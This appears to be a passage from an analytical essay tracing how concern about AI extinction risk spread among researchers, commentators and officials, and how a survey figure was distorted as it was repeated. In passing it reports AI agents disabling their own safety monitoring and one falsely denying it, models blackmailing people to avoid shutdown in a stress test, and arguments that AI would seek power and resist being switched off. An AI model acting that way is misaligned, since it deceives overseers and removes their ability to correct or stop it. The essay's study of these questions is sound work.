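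OpenAI ran the agents, decided how closely to watch them and chose what to publish, so the incidents were not a random sample of what AI agents do. A later count might be higher than 19 because agents are getting worse, because more people use them, or because the company is looking harder and being more candid. We can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tasks the agents completed.

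The earlier arguments also influenced what people looked for. Researchers test AI systems for resistance to shutdown partly because Wiener, Bostrom and others gave reasons to expect it. That is a good reason to run a test, and a system may still pass. But it means that the community whose ranking is in question helped decide which failures would be looked for and reported.

Earlier contact with the community's arguments also influences how people interpret new evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. ABC News reported that month in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Someone who has read Bostrom may see an early form of loss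 of control, while a software engineer who hasn't may see carelessly set permissions.

Suppose the engineer and Bostrom's reader both start out thinking it 20% likely that advanced AI tends to escape human control, and both think such an incident 80% likely if it does. The engineer thinks ordinary, fixable software would produce the incident 40% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability to 33%. Bostrom's reader thinks ordinary software would do so only 4% of the time, which gives a ratio of 20 and raises it to 83%. If the 4% is right, the incident largely vindicates the reader's framing, but if the 40% is right, the reader has greatly overestimated the strength of the evidence. Both become more worried on the same day whichever estimate is right, so we can't tell from the date which one is.

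Predictions from before the event are more useful, provided they are specific enough to be proved wrong. Wiener's 1960 warning fits an agent that goes beyond the intent of its instructions, but it also fits the bottle factory and almost any badly specified program. A more specific prediction would be that more capable agents weaken the monitoring they are under more often, even when their instructions clearly forbid it. Researchers could test that across several generations of models and ask people who don't know the prediction to classify the incidents.

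## How leading AI researchers came to worry, or did not

Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are among the most respected AI researchers to warn that AI could wipe out humanity, and each has explained publicly how he came to worry. Interviewers had asked them about the danger years before ChatGPT, so we can compare these accounts with what they said at the time.

### Stuart Russell's textbook

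Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised the subject before the circle around Bostrom and Yudkowsky existed. The 1995 first edition of the field's standard textbook, which he wrote with Peter Norvig, closed with a discussion called "What if we succeed?", as Chace notes in *Professor Stuart Russell's talk at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risks*. Russell can't have got the question from effective altruists, though he may have got it from Turing, Wiener and Good, who had asked much the same thing decades earlier.

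Stuart Russell asked in his textbook what happens if AI succeeds, but Henshall writes in the TIME profile *Stuart Russell* that the question began to preoccupy Russell only around 2013, nearly twenty years later.

A film prompted the warning that Russell published in April 2014 with Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek. He told the story to the writer Martin Ford for a book of interviews, *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018). An American radio network wanted his opinion of *Transcendence*, in which colleagues upload a dying AI professor's mind to a computer and the result threatens to take over the world. Russell was living in Paris, where the film wasn't showing, so he saw it during a stopover in Boston. The article was presented as a review, but he told Ford its real point was that people could hand control of their future to something more intelligent than themselves.

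The article appeared before *Superintelligence*, but Tegmark soon helped to start the Future of Life Institute, and Russell joined the Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk the same year. *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015) describes his 2015 lecture there on how to contain AI and align it with human values. That November, *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, described Russell as one of Bostrom's most vocal supporters in AI. Russell's 1995 question therefore arose independently of the movement, but his conclusions from 2014 onwards may not have.

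Russell did change the argument, though. By the field's usual definition, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. He told Ford that this is a mistake, because a machine that is more intelligent than people and has different objectives will probably achieve its objectives, and people won't achieve theirs. He would rather build machines whose actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives, without writing those objectives into the machine. *AI and Uncertainty* traces the idea to a winter evening on the Paris Metro in 2014. That could mean January or December, so we can't tell whether he had read Bostrom's book by then.

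Wiener had described the fault in 1960, but Russell blamed it on a definition much like the one in his own textbook. Someone who was only repeating Bostrom would have had no reason to do that. Russell had also collected 25 to 30 arguments from his colleagues for ignoring the danger. One was that people could simply switch the machine off, which he compared to saying that beating a champion Go program is easy because you only have to put the stones in the right places. He had plainly considered objections, although he thought none of them made sense.

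### Yoshua Bengio, who heard it and wasn't worried

Bengio founded Mila, a large deep-learning institute in Montreal. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, a late-2023 interview, he said he had first encountered the idea of existential risk from AI about a decade earlier. David Krueger, who was then one of his master's students and later co-wrote the 2020 research agenda with Critch, was very worried, but Bengio didn't pay much attention.

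Bengio dismissed the danger in public more than once. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (January 2016), Knight asked him whether AI might start improving itself and become hard to control. Bengio replied that machines learn slowly, from millions of examples, and that he was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

In July 2017 the effective-altruist funder Open Philanthropy recommended $2.4 million for Mila's research on risks from advanced AI. Bengio and his co-investigators were to receive $1.6 million of this, according to Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017). A commenter on the forum post *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research* remembered Bengio as "pretty dismissive" three years earlier and thought a Future of Life Institute conference had changed his mind. Another commenter gave Krueger much of the credit for Bengio's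 interest.

The money and the meetings had persuaded Bengio that the research was worth doing, but not that the danger was near. In the interview book published in November 2018, he told Ford that he was "not concerned" about warnings like those of Musk and Hawking. He said it was fine for some people to study the question, but the scenarios were "science fiction as far as I'm concerned" and might distract from killer robots and discrimination. His grants and contacts alone could wrongly suggest that the movement had won him over.

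Bengio then read a preprint of Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that he understood the argument intellectually and became more aware of the risk. He still thought AI research was on a good course, because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away.

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, apparently because of more computing power and data rather than any new principle. Bengio had spent over two years on a method that might supply the reasoning such systems still lacked, so he had his own reasons to think they could acquire it. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, and in March 2023 he signed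 an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems.

Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers a formula that helps to show what had changed. It uses four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
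- D: existing defences will protect us anyway.

The risk is then roughly:

A × [1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)] × (1 − D)

Bengio leaves the numbers to the reader. Suppose someone puts B and C at 50% each and D at 60%. Everything after A then has a combined probability of 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. If A is 5%, the risk is 1.5%. If A rises to 50%, the risk rises to 15%, even though this person has learned nothing new about whether AI would turn on people.

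ChatGPT mainly changed Bengio's estimate of A, which few people are better qualified to judge. For the other three, he relied more on arguments he had heard from Krueger, Russell and others, and he says that answering the poll takes expertise in several fields besides AI. But he read more about AI safety in 2023 and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable, which a machine-learning researcher is also well qualified to judge. He seems to have adopted the view on its merits, after a delay of about ten years, when new evidence supplied the missing premise.

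Bengio then went beyond what he had read. He told Obsolete that even if researchers learned to build safe AI, a few people might choose to build machines with their own interests and an instinct for self-preservation. In that case, he said, "you don't even need all the complicated arguments" about alignment.

### Geoffrey Hinton and Nick Bostrom at the Royal Society

Hinton, who did as much as anyone to create deep learning, discussed the danger with Bostrom in 2015, eight years before he left Google to warn about it. Both men spoke at a Royal Society meeting in London that year, and Bostrom complained from the stage that people fell into two camps, those who thought controlling AI was probably hopeless and those who thought it would be easy. Later, according to The New Yorker, Hinton told Bostrom that he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070" and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless".

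Hinton's reason was that governments would use AI to terrorise people, though his remark sounds like a reply to Bostrom's talk. Bostrom asked why he did the research, then, and Hinton said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When the reporter asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton compared it to a child controlling its parents, and said that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. So in 2015 he already accepted much of Bostrom's case, but he thought the problem was more than half a century away.

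In 2018, three years after talking to Bostrom, Hinton went further and compared AI with other dangers, which few researchers have done. He rejected the effective-altruist ranking, telling Ford that two existential threats were "much bigger than AI": global nuclear war, and a disgruntled graduate student making a virus that was highly contagious, lethal and slow to cause symptoms. He said people should worry about those, "not ultra-intelligent systems".

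Hinton has given several reasons for changing his mind. One was that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he mentions in Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*. Another came from his own research. In Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, he describes trying to build AI that used as little energy as the brain, which runs on about 12 watts. The more his system resembled a brain, the worse it performed. He concluded that digital intelligence was better, after believing the opposite for fifty years.

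The main advantage he sees is that copies of an AI model can share what they learn. A model's knowledge is stored in the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. Thousands of identical copies can each learn from different data and then pool the changes to those strengths, so every copy gains what any one of them has learned. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring. They have to put what they know into words, and Bengio puts the capacity of speech at 39 bits per second.

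Hinton already accepted most of the premises of this argument in 2018. He told Ford that nobody could use another person's connection strengths, and that very advanced AI would need communities of systems that pooled what they learned from data. This didn't alarm him then, because he still thought machines would take a long time to reason as well as people.

The next step in Hinton's warning is that AI would have "a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals: get more control" (Rothman, 2023, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*). Bostrom had made nearly the same point in *Superintelligence*, where a machine with a harmless objective gathers resources and makes sure nobody can turn it off. Hinton could have thought of it himself, but because he and Bostrom met in 2015, it can't be treated as independent of Bostrom's view. Hinton doesn't claim to have been first. In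 The New Yorker's radio interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, he calls himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks".

### "Without talking to each other"

Bengio spoke out about AI's risks in March 2023, and Hinton left Google a few weeks later. That August, Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached much the same view "without talking to each other". Both estimated that AI would outperform people at everything in 5 to 20 years.

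Bengio and Hinton may well have become alarmed separately, since Bengio signed the open letter before Hinton said anything in public. But their published arguments are not separate. Bengio's essay from that summer credits a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May for the argument that human-level AI would automatically become superhuman because of how digital systems share what they learn. Their matching estimates of 5 to 20 years are weak evidence either way, since that is a natural range for someone who thinks something might be close but isn't sure.

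They also had much in common before 2023. Bengio chose his field around 1985 partly because of Hinton's papers. Later a Canadian research fund paid for small meetings between Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who is now a prominent sceptic about AI risk. Hinton told Ford that they "could really share unpublished ideas" there while most of the field ignored them. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. People who have reasoned about neural networks in the same way for thirty years are likely to react alike to the same surprise, even if they never discuss it.

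LeCun had the same training as Hinton and Bengio, took part in the same meetings, won the same prize and saw the same chatbots, but he wasn't alarmed. Their shared background therefore can't have made alarm inevitable, and the agreement between Hinton and Bengio is somewhat stronger evidence than it would be if everyone like them had agreed.

Bengio had supervised Krueger and read Russell, and Hinton had talked to Bostrom, so neither was independent of the earlier literature. The claim that they came to worry "without talking to each other" is believable, but it covers only the two of them in the spring of 2023.

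### Can we trust what they remember?

People often give inaccurate accounts of how they changed their minds. In 1973 the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman had a persuasive student argue high-school pupils out of their opinions on busing for racial integration. Many of the pupils then remembered having always held something close to their new opinions. People also misjudge what influenced them. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. None mentioned its position when explaining the choice.

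Hinton and Bengio both say they used to think the danger was remote, and their interviews from 2015 to 2018 support this. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reports that Hinton told the New York Times he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", which is close to what he told Bostrom.

The details of Bengio's accounts are less reliable. He gives his old estimate as decades to centuries in his essay and as 20 to 100 years in his FAQ. He gives his new estimate, 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence in one and 95% in the other. He told Obsolete that he hadn't paid much attention to existential risk, but he says in the FAQ that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade, though he may have meant the social effects of AI in general. The essay leaves out the 2017 grant and mentions Krueger only in the acknowledgements.

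The cause of the change is even harder to know. Hinton's stories about the joke, the low-energy research and the sharing of knowledge don't contradict each other, but he can't know how he would have reacted to PaLM if he had never met Bostrom. Bengio likewise can't know whether ChatGPT would have made him think of extinction if Krueger and Russell hadn't told him what to look for.

Bengio warns that confirmation bias and self-serving bias can affect people on both sides, himself included. Self-serving bias would mostly push an AI researcher away from worrying about the risk. Bengio describes how painful it was to question his life's work, so his change of mind went against an obvious interest. The fame that can come with speaking out partly makes up for this. Toronto Life reports that Hinton had more than a thousand interview requests in a few months and a dinner invitation from Canada's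 prime minister.

The press also selects what the public hears. The AI researcher Jeff Clune told Toronto Life that people noticed Hinton because it is rare to see anyone change sides. A scientist who grew calmer, or who considered the danger and went on as before, is much less newsworthy. Bengio has since become more hopeful about building systems that are "safe by design", according to The Singju Post's notes to a later interview, but this has received far less attention than his alarm.

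### Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and other sceptics

LeCun has known the arguments for years. When he ran Facebook's AI lab, he was already telling reporters that robots wouldn't seek world domination (Axios, *Facebook's Yann LeCun: robots won't seek world domination*). He thinks the urge to dominate comes from evolution in a social species rather than from intelligence.

This does not answer Hinton or Bostrom, who think a machine would seek control because control is useful for almost any goal, not because it enjoys power. LeCun addressed that argument in a 2019 exchange on Facebook with Russell, who argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, since it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. LeCun replied that this would happen only if people able to build such a machine were foolish enough to give it a badly chosen goal with no safeguards. He expects designers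 to add safeguards and correct faults as they appear, as engineers did with aircraft. The disagreement is then about whether designers would find the serious faults in time. Russell and Bengio doubt it, because designers might not get a second try with a machine more intelligent than they are.

LeCun also argued in 2024 that language models understood the physical world poorly, couldn't really plan and would not lead to human-level AI. In late 2025 he left Meta, Facebook's parent company, to start a company to build a different kind of system. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, which weakens any reassurance based on their limits, but his argument about safeguards doesn't depend on them.

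Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, said in 2015 that fearing killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he discussed the risk with both Hinton and Bengio and remained unconvinced, saying he couldn't see how AI would cause extinction. Ng is one of the few AI researchers who have compared AI with other dangers. When he thought about existential risks, he thought of pandemics, climate change and asteroids, and he expected AI to be a key part of the solution to them.

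Ng later tried to get GPT-4 to kill everyone by giving it a pretend command for starting a nuclear war and reasons to use it, but GPT-4 did not use it. That is mildly reassuring about GPT-4, but Hinton and Bengio are worried about more capable and more autonomous systems. Ng also thinks that talk of extinction helps large companies obtain regulation that would crush open-source competitors. That could explain why some companies repeat the warning, but it is a poor explanation of Bengio's concern, since he has stayed in academia.

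Other sceptics based their doubts more on timing. In 2015 the Stanford professor Edward Feigenbaum told The New Yorker that AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, said nobody responsible expected anything remotely like it within five to ten years, though he said he could be wrong and asked for evidence. One forecast of slow progress had already failed. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that machines would need at least twenty years to be able to describe the content of an image. A month later Google announced a system that could write captions.

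Fei-Fei Li of Stanford called extinction "an interesting thought experiment" in a public conversation with Hinton, according to Information Age. Her own anxiety about AI began in 2018 with the misuse of Facebook data for political advertising. Some people disagree about values rather than facts. Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called opposition to superintelligent AI speciesist, and Bengio told Obsolete that the AI researcher Richard Sutton had made the same arguments. Someone with that view could expect machines to take over from humanity and still not call it a catastrophe.

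### What the dissent does to the count

A list of researchers who warn about extinction would include only Russell, Bengio and Hinton from this section. The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award are a fairer sample, though a tiny one, because the prize committee chose them for their work on neural networks, not for their opinions about risk. None of the three warned of extinction in 2018, but two of them do now.

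| Researcher | Could AI wipe out humanity? | AI compared with other dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | Yes | Uses nuclear weapons as an analogy, without ranking them |
| Bengio | Yes, a serious concern since 2023 | Misuse could be "on par with nuclear war and pandemics" |
| Hinton | Yes, an urgent concern since 2023 | Below nuclear war and an engineered virus in 2018; in 2023, perhaps more urgent than climate change |
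| LeCun | Not a realistic worry | Sees no comparable threat from AI |
| Ng | Sees no plausible way | Expects AI to help against pandemics, climate change and asteroids |

None of the five ranks AI above both nuclear war and pandemics in these statements. So the two most famous converts do not clearly endorse the claim that AI is the largest risk, and Ng rejected it, as Hinton did in 2018.

LeCun and Ng reject the weaker claim that AI could cause a catastrophe, and both have argued the matter with people who believe it. Leaving them out of the count would overstate the agreement. Their views aren't fully independent of each other either, because both have built careers and companies on AI and share the field's confidence that faults can be fixed as they arise.

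The objection that the danger is far off is weaker now than when Feigenbaum and Etzioni made it. Bengio and Hinton used to make it too, and both dropped it when the systems improved. This is a reason to take their change of mind seriously, but also to be cautious about their new forecast of 5 to 20 years. By their own account, they had misjudged the speed of progress by decades, even though they were among the people who understood neural networks best.

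## Tracing arguments, citations and repeated figures

People often can't remember accurately where they got a view, but anyone can compare written claims word by word. Since 2023, many people have repeated the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. That figure comes from 162 people's answers to a single survey question in the summer of 2022.

### 162 answers

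AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the original wording. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. It asked random subsets of respondents two questions about extinction. The first was how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species, and the median answer was 5%. The second was how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10%.

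The claim that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10% risk fits only the survey's second question. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin's fact-check from May 2023, reports that 162 people answered that question and 81 of them gave 10% or more. Another 149 answered the first question. Sundin fairly complains that people who quote the survey pick the question with the higher median. The question with the lower median is also the broader one.

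But Sundin also makes a mistake by dividing 162 by 4,271 and calling the result, 4%, a response rate. AI Impacts never showed most of those 4,271 people the question. The survey's response rate was 17%, and AI Impacts partly blames its own terse write-up for this sort of confusion. The small number of answers does make the figure imprecise. With 162 answers, chance alone could easily move a result of 50% by eight percentage points in either direction.

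### From half to "a majority"

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, made the claim famous in a talk to heads of institutions and media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. They then released the talk as a podcast on 24 March 2023. The summary of the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023) says that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct from their inability to control AI. The summary retains the loss of control but omits the disempowerment, and it attributes the answers of 162 respondents to AI researchers in general.

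In the talk, as transcribed on The Singju Post, the speakers also compare AI to a plane, asking whether you would board if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. Sundin objects that nobody has built this plane or knows how to, so the question is more like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet.

On the same day as the podcast, Harris and Raskin published a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), which contains different errors. It restored the mention of disempowerment but replaced the mention of losing control with "future A.I. systems", which sounds like the question with the 5% median. It also described the respondents as over 700 top academics and researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". Roughly that many people answered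 at least part of the survey, but AI Impacts had found them through conference papers, whether or not they worked for a company. The essay linked to the survey page, so readers could have checked.

*Hold your AI horses experts warn* (2023), on the South African site Stuff, later repeated the claim, crediting the essay and giving its number as "700 AI academics and researchers". Max Tegmark also repeated the claim in Time, but left out both the loss of control and the disempowerment.

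According to *Video Link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the television presenter Lester Holt said that nearly half of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This matches the 48% who gave that answer to a different question, in which AI Impacts asked about five possible long-run outcomes. Holt left out that AI Impacts had told respondents to assume that machines better than humans at every task would one day exist. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* also warns that the question was not specifically about extinction.

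Nearly three years later, Lord Strasburger made the claim in the House of Lords. He told a debate on 29 January 2026 that "a majority" of researchers in a 2022 survey saw at least a 10% chance that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would cause an outcome as bad as extinction (Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, 2026).

| Version | Who gave 10% or more | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
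| The survey question, 2022 | 81 of 162 respondents | Human inability to control AI | Extinction or similar disempowerment |
| Center for Humane Technology, March 2023 | Half of AI researchers | Human inability to control AI | Extinction |
| Harari and colleagues, March 2023 | Half of over 700 people | Future AI systems | Extinction or similar disempowerment |
| Tegmark in Time, quoted by Sundin | Half of AI researchers | AI | Extinction |
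| Holt, in *Video Link* | Nearly half of researchers | AI | Extremely bad outcome |
| Strasburger, in Hansard, January 2026 | A majority of researchers | A superintelligence | As bad as extinction |

Exactly half is not a majority, and neither extinction question mentioned superintelligence. But when AI Impacts repeated the control question in 2023, 51% of 661 people gave 10% or more, so "a majority" would have been correct for that survey. Strasburger may have confused the two surveys.

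Official papers were more careful. In a briefing on loss of control for another debate three weeks earlier, the House of Lords Library gave no survey figure and said that experts disagree about when, if ever, AI systems that actively undermine human control will become a significant risk.

### What the errors show

Odd errors are the most useful for tracing a claim, as they are with scribes. The plane comparison is so odd that anyone who repeats it has almost certainly come across Harris and Raskin's version, directly or through somebody else. Writing "AI researchers" instead of "the researchers who answered" is much weaker evidence, because people do that with surveys all the time. Tegmark could have got the figure from the talk, the survey page or a colleague. Sundin notes that the claim had been going around since late 2022, before the podcast came out.

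Strasburger's errors don't identify a source either, since none of the earlier versions in the table includes the words "a majority" or mentions a superintelligence. Lord Hunt, who opened the debate, thanked ControlAI for its support. ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but his thanks don't show that it gave Strasburger the figure.

We can be much more confident that these versions aren't separate pieces of evidence, because they all come from one survey of 162 people, with a margin of error of eight points. Someone who met the claim in the talk, the essay, Time and the Lords might mistake them for four surveys of that size, which would give 648 answers and a margin of about four points.

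The people who repeated the figure may not have got their concern from it. Strasburger also talked about surveillance, hacking, pathogens and nuclear war, and could have been worried for years before looking for a number. Most of the respondents came from outside the effective altruism movement, so a peer who relies on the figure is mainly trusting machine-learning researchers rather than effective altruists.

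The 2023 result suggests that copying distorted the wording more than the number. About half of the researchers who answer this question do give 10% or more.

### Power as a means to an end

Arguments are harder to trace than figures because people can rephrase them completely. Hinton and Russell both use versions of one of the best-known arguments, that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to acquire power and avoid being shut down.

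*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites both an early source for this argument (a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro) and two intermediaries (Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an essay by Joseph Carlsmith). It credits Bostrom with the name "instrumental convergence thesis", which covers four intermediate goals: staying in operation, gaining resources, getting smarter and keeping one's final goals unchanged. The paper restates the argument without adding new premises. Its own contribution is to assess three objections to worrying about existential risk.

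Omohundro wrote three years before effective altruism had a name, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already been publishing on AI for years, so the date doesn't show that Omohundro was independent of them. Later sources have closer links. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, and AI Impacts thanks Carlsmith for help with its 2022 survey.

In that survey, AI Impacts also tested the argument on outsiders by showing respondents a passage in which Stuart Russell says that a capable system will try to keep existing and gain resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". Of those who answered, 82% said the passage described a problem of at least moderate importance, and 4% said the problem wasn't real. But 40% thought it less valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, while 27% thought it more valuable.

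This is better evidence than the 10% figure that people were judging on the merits, because they had just read the specific argument they were asked about. But three of the five possible answers began with "Yes", which may have encouraged agreement. Some respondents may also have been agreeing with the passage's second point, that a machine will often sacrifice whatever its instructions leave out. Even so, the answers suggest that many researchers accept the problem without sharing the movement's sense of urgency.

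In 2026 Strasburger made the argument in the Lords without naming a source, saying that a superintelligence might learn that resources, influence and protection from shutdown help it achieve its goals. In the same debate the Bishop of Hereford said that "early experimental examples of super AI" had threatened to blackmail their programmers to avoid being switched off. The bishop was probably thinking of *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic that the House of Lords Library describes. Nobody had built a "super AI". The experiment placed existing AI models with harmless business goals in a made-up company, where they resorted to blackmail.

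The experiment adds evidence that another citation of Omohundro would not, because the models could have behaved well. But it was a stress test, so it shows that models can behave this way without showing how often they would in ordinary use.

### Machines smarter than people

The argument that people could lose control of machines smarter than themselves is much older. Samuel Butler made roughly this argument in 1863, and Turing applied it to computers in 1951. Later writers credit different people. The House of Lords Library cites Turing directly, alongside the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a review led by Bengio. Swoboda and colleagues cite I. J. Good's 1965 paper for one step of the argument, that a self-improving machine would quickly surpass people.

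Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, trace the idea from Good through Vinge and Kurzweil to Bostrom and Tegmark, whose views they call influential in effective altruism. The order is plausible, but they did not measure it. Their study compares three manifesto-style texts, one each from Yudkowsky's institute, the investor Marc Andreessen and DAIR. A single line of descent also leaves out anyone who took the idea directly from Turing or Good, as Russell may have done for his 1995 textbook.

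The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* has a version of the loss-of-control argument with different premises. As the House of Lords Library summarises it, people could lose control passively, by no longer supervising AI systems properly. They might trust the systems too much, the systems' decisions might be too fast or complex to follow, or competition might push organisations to automate more than they can oversee. This doesn't require a machine that seeks power or is smarter than people. It is closer to Pueyo's argument about competing firms than to Bostrom's. Someone who worries about loss of control for these reasons has probably not just copied the movement's case, though getting from poor supervision to extinction takes further steps.

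### Whom the official papers cite

*Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the British government published before the 2023 Bletchley summit, thanks eight outside reviewers, including Bengio, the early effective altruist Paul Christiano and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI hype. The reviewers only commented on the text. A forum post, *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI”*, quotes the paper's conclusion that catastrophic loss of control "remains a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

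The same passage says that losing control would be catastrophic only if AI had power over "systems with significant impacts, such as military or financial systems". The House of Lords Library briefing uses almost the same phrase, with "weapons" in place of "military". It cites another British government paper from October 2023 and the 2025 international report. At least some of the agreement between official documents therefore comes from officials openly quoting other officials.

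The briefing has 17 notes supporting its account of what loss of control is, how it could happen and how likely it is. They cite 11 different sources, but 10 of the 17 notes cite the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*.

To count links with effective altruism, we need a rule. Suppose a source counts if its first-named author or its publisher has received money from Open Philanthropy, or if an early effective altruist co-founded the publisher. Three of the 11 sources then count:

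- The 2025 international report counts because Bengio is its first author and was due to share in the 2017 grant to Mila.
- An October 2025 update to that report counts for the same reason.
- *Agentic misalignment* counts because Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic.

The other eight are Turing, five British public bodies, an article by ControlAI's Andrea Miotti and an article that calls the fears overdone.

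The three linked sources appear in 11 of the 17 notes, which makes the movement look dominant. But if grants don't count as links, only *Agentic misalignment* is still linked, and it appears in one note. The result depends almost entirely on how we treat one grant to Bengio, who was still calling extinction scenarios science fiction the following year. Counting the international report as one source also hides whose work it draws on. To find out, someone would have to apply the same rule to the report's references.

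Reference lists probably understate dissent as well. Swoboda and colleagues found that critics of existential risk mostly make their case in opinion pieces, blogs and social media, and hardly ever in scholarly papers. A government writer who prefers academic sources will therefore cite few sceptics, even if there are many. In the Lords briefing, for example, the article that calls the fears overdone is from The Economist.

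### Peer-reviewed research on AI safety

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, looked at the research field more broadly. They searched two databases of academic papers in November 2023 and added more papers by following up 11 influential ones. They narrowed 2,783 results to 383, recorded which terms appeared together in titles and abstracts, and sorted the papers by the kind of risk they addressed.

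The terms formed four clusters: the effects of AI on people and society, safe reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), supervised learning (training on labelled examples), and attacks designed to fool AI systems. Noisy or unusual data was the most common of eight kinds of risk. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which includes whether a machine will let people correct it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely an extension of older safety engineering, and that equating the field with existential risk is misleading.

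Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method partly produced this result. They searched for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", which brings in work by many researchers who make algorithms robust to noisy data but don't think of themselves as part of AI safety. They also left out forums such as LessWrong and most papers that had not been peer reviewed, where much of the work on existential risk appears. Both choices make the movement's arguments look rarer than they are, as they partly acknowledge.

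The study measures which topics appear together, not citations or co-authorship, so it can't show whether ideas passed from effective altruists to other researchers. It does show that a paper can count as AI safety research without being about extinction. The number of such papers per year has grown since 2016, but this isn't evidence that more researchers now accept the effective-altruist view that AI is the leading catastrophic risk.

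## Tracing people from the movement into universities and governments

Citations miss much of the influence people have on each other. An adviser can persuade a minister in conversation, and a student can take a view from a reading group into a government job. Tracing people's jobs and grants can uncover such links, but a shared employer or funder shows only that one person had the opportunity to influence another. To show that an adviser influenced an official, we would need to know what the official thought beforehand, or find a decision that would have gone differently without the adviser.

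### Forums, forecasts and prizes

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a study of how the AI safety community sustains itself. They describe four practices: providing online forums and careers advice, forecasting AI progress, publishing safety research and holding prize competitions. Members then take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which Ahmed and colleagues think guarantees the community a continuing say in debates about AI.

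All four practices can test a view as well as spread it. Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who has spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, told the Washington Post in 2023 that the community's forums work like peer review, because writers revise their posts in response to comments. But he thought this bypassed vetting by outside experts. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. If reviewers learned the subject from the same few books as the writer, their approval is weaker evidence for an argument than an outsider's would be.

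Public forecasting has a similar drawback, because newcomers see what everyone else thinks before they settle on their own estimates. But public forecasts can also be checked against what happened, as Matthews did with the community's record.

The prizes are better evidence that the community wanted criticism. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that bore on its basic assumptions about AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* lists exposing those assumptions to outside scrutiny as one reason for the contest. FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed, so the fund probably never paid. Open Philanthropy ran its own contest the next year and received 135 entries (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

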